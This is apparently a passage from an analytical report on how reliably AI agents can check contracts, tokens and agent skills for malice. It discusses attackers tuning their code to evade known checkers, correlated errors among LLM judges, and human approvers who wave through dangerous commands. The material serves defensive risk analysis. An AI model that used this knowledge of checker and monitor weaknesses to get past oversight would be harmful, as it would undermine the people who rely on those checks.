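This risk may be acceptable to a company with large reserves, which would earn about $20,000 from the 1,000 calls and lose about $2,000 on average. Someone whose whole savings are the $10,000 would have an 18% chance of losing everything. To keep that chance below 1%, the risk per call would have to be about 0.001%, a twentieth of the risk with the current checker.

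The calculation assumes that each call is a separate risk. But a thousand calls to one unchanging contract depend largely on a single verdict, so an agent that keeps to a few familiar contracts takes fewer separate risks than the calculation assumes. Upgrading one of those contracts adds a new risk.

### Authors who respond to the checker

Applying Bayes' rule requires the checker's recall on the items an agent will meet. If every malicious author ran the same checker first and published only what it cleared, recall would be zero, and a cleared item in the half-malicious market would have a 51% chance of being malicious, slightly more than the 50% before the check. If only one in ten did this, the chance would be 18%, up from 11% if none did.

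Fraudsters also adopt signs that buyers find reassuring. *Do not rug on me* (2022), a study of tokens on the exchange Uniswap, examined Unicrypt, a service that locks a project's deposit in the trading pool to protect against rug pulls. Of the 745 labelled tokens that used it, 725 (97.3%) were malicious, compared with 97.7% of all labelled tokens. A buyer could therefore learn almost nothing from the lock about whether a token was malicious.

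A high score on known attacks is therefore only a starting point. The recall that matters is recall against attackers who knew about the checker and had time to adapt to it, and few of the studies described here measured that.

### Checks that fail together

An agent could run several checks and act only if all of them clear the item, but language models don't make their mistakes independently. If they did, clearances from three checkers with the borrowed error rates would lower the probability that the item is harmful from 50% to just under 0.2%, barely low enough to justify risking $10,000 for $20.

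Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models judge which of two answers was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time. Although they come from different companies, they made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. By the study's formula, n judges with an average error correlation of c provide as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1) × c) independent judges, so these three are equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges.

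Suppose two checkers with the borrowed rates made errors this strongly correlated on both malicious and safe items. They would both miss the same 7.4% of malicious items, compared with 1.5% if their errors were independent. If both cleared an item, the probability that it was malicious would fall from 50% to 7%, compared with 1.6% if their errors were independent.

Adding more models doesn't necessarily solve this. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine models from seven families on judging whether one statement follows from another. Together, they were equivalent to about two independent votes and did not meaningfully outperform the best single model. Neither result comes from judging whether code is malicious, so the models' errors may be more or less correlated on that task.

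Different kinds of judge are less likely to make the same mistakes. Hossain and colleagues found an error correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and small open ones. But the small models were much less accurate, and a majority vote of the mixed panel was right slightly less often (91.5%) than a vote of the three leading models (93.3%). An agent may do better by combining different kinds of evidence, such as a code review and a simulation. Even then, the result of one check can cause an error in another. Because of a clean simulation, Ghosh's reviewing model approved pools whose code was about to change.

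Agreement between checkers is more useful when they flag an item than when they clear it. In *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026), two detectors agreed in flagging 133 skills, of which only 3 were false alarms. One of the detectors produced 20 of the study's 27 false alarms by flagging skills that the other did not. Researchers can verify flags by inspecting the skills, but they seldom inspect skills that every checker cleared, so shared misses mostly stay hidden.

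Scanners may rarely agree because they look for different things, so disagreement doesn't show that they are independent. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) examined 35,600 skills flagged by at least one of three scanners, and 82% of them were flagged by only one. In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) compared three scanners on the same hub with the judgement of two specialists who had not seen the scanners' verdicts. The scanners found between 22% and 61% of the skills that the specialists thought needed review. Xiong and Zhang conclude that neither a single scanner's verdict nor a majority vote can be treated as the truth.

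### How common scams are

Published estimates of the share of scam tokens range from under 5% to nearly 98%. Chainalysis estimated that 4.52% of tokens launched in 2024 had trading that may point to a pump-and-dump scheme, in which insiders drive up the price and then sell, according to Economy Middle East's *Suspected wash trading on blockchains estimated at $2.57 billion in trading volume*. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Hype to Collapse*, labelled 76,469 of 100,063 new tokens on three Solana exchanges as rug pulls, a term they also use for pump-and-dumps. They cite an estimate by Kalal and colleagues of about 55% for Solana.

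The table applies the borrowed error rates to each estimate. The last column gives the most an agent could put at risk for a gain of $20.

| Estimate | Share of scams | Chance that a cleared token is a scam | Largest exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chainalysis, all tokens launched in 2024 | 4.5% | 0.6% | $3,355 |
| Kalal and colleagues, new tokens or pools on Solana | 55% | 13% | $130 |
| Chen and colleagues, new tokens on three Solana exchanges | 76% | 29% | $49 |
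| *Do not rug on me*, labelled tokens on Uniswap | 97.7% | 84% | $4 |

The estimates differ partly because they count different tokens. Chainalysis includes every token launched, while Chen and colleagues left out the many that never reach a trading pool. The Uniswap figure covers only tokens that the researchers could label. An agent needs to know the share among the tokens it is likely to be offered, which nobody has measured. If the agent can't tell which estimate applies, it can limit its exposure to an amount that would be acceptable if the worst plausible estimate were correct.

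The figures for Solana are also too optimistic for an agent that checks code. Solana's tokens all run on one standard program, so a creator can't hide a trap in the token's code. Of the rug pulls that Chen and colleagues labelled, 60,402 were pump-and-dumps and 15,606 were withdrawals of the pool's money. Only 461 abused the power to freeze holders' accounts, which is a visible setting. A code checker would judge nearly all the others safe.

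Estimates of how many skills are malicious are no more settled. Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Context Matters*, report that the scanners of three marketplaces classed 46.8%, 23% and 6% of skills as malicious. Cisco's scanner flagged 55% of benign skills when Truong-Le and colleagues tested it. At that rate, a scanner would exceed all three figures even in a collection with no malicious skills. When Holzbauer and colleagues compared 2,887 flagged cases with the software projects they came from, only 15 (0.52%) still looked suspicious.

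A respectable project is not proof of safety, though. The same study found that marketplaces listed 121 skills from seven abandoned repositories, which an attacker could have taken over. One of the skills had more than 1,000 recorded installations.

### Limiting the damage

An agent that can't make its verdicts more reliable can still limit the harm a mistake does, or choose to deal with safer code. Both approaches turn away or slow down some honest business.

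| Response | Cost in honest business | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| List of allowed contracts | Refuses all unlisted contracts; blocked a sixth of honest tasks in Ghosh's tests | Scripted attacks, one author |
| Spending cap | Refuses large trades, and small ones once the budget is used up; 9 of 200 honest transactions | Same tests |
| Separate low-value wallet | Refuses anything above its balance | Arithmetic only |
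| Isolation | Blocks tasks that need files or a network until someone grants access | Developers' experience |
| Delay | Loses opportunities that expire | Recorded lifespans of rug pulls |
| Human approval | Slows every task; people also refuse some safe requests | Two experiments with very different results |

A list of allowed contracts lowers the base rate because someone has vetted every contract on it. The list protects only as well as that vetting, and in Ghosh's tests it missed 40 of the 50 attacks in which the chain changed after the check. Such a list suits an agent that handles large sums through a few contracts.

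Caps and separate wallets reduce the amount exposed. If an agent can lose at most $500, a $20 gain justifies acting whenever the probability that the code is malicious is below 3.8%. Even flagged items fall below that threshold when the base rate is 0.16%. A wallet holding $200 that the owner refills after each theft would lose about $40 on average over 1,000 cleared calls, compared with about $2,000 when each call exposes $10,000. Automatic refills without a limit would undo much of this protection. OpenZeppelin (2026) points to ERC-8226, a draft standard for mandates that restrict what an agent may do, for how long and with how much money.

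Isolation does the same for skills and packages. Zhuang and colleagues note that a skill can't alter or delete a project's files if the agent has read-only access to them. However, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls a sandbox safe but "high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability.

There is surprisingly strong evidence for waiting before acting on a new token. Half of the rug pulls that Chen and colleagues recorded began to pay out within about 35 minutes of the token's creation, and three-quarters within about 93 minutes. Their figures imply that at most a tenth had yet to pay out after a day. They also checked 100 tokens they had not labelled as rug pulls and found nine rug pulls that unfolded over three to seven days. Allowing for these, if an agent waited a day and avoided tokens that had already collapsed, less than a third of the remaining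 tokens would be scams, down from more than three-quarters.

Delay is useless for a trade that lasts seconds. Fraudsters could also respond to a delay by waiting longer, but they would then have to keep up the pretence, and most now cash out within hours.

A person who approves an agent's requests can also make errors. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who approved commands while working on a coding task. Partway through, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while an automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

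Anthropic was justifying its decision to make the classifier the default, and the testers were not risking their own files. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how many safe ones each would have stopped. But the decline over a session fits Anthropic's finding that users approve 97% of such requests in practice.

The people in Qin and Duan's wallet experiment did far better when they saw explanations, refusing 86% of high-risk requests and 11% of low-risk ones. Even that may not be enough. If an agent at the 0.16% base rate passed its flagged items to such people, about 0.6% of the items they approved would still be malicious, which is too many to risk $10,000 for $20. With Anthropic's testers, the figure would be about 3%, barely below the 3.4% before review. A person adds more by finding out something the agent can't, for example by phoning the supplier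 to confirm an address.

An agent that needs a person's judgement should ask once, before a large commitment, and use caps to handle smaller decisions. Anthropic's users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. Many of those rejections probably had nothing to do with safety, but they show that people read a plan more critically than they read repeated requests to run commands.
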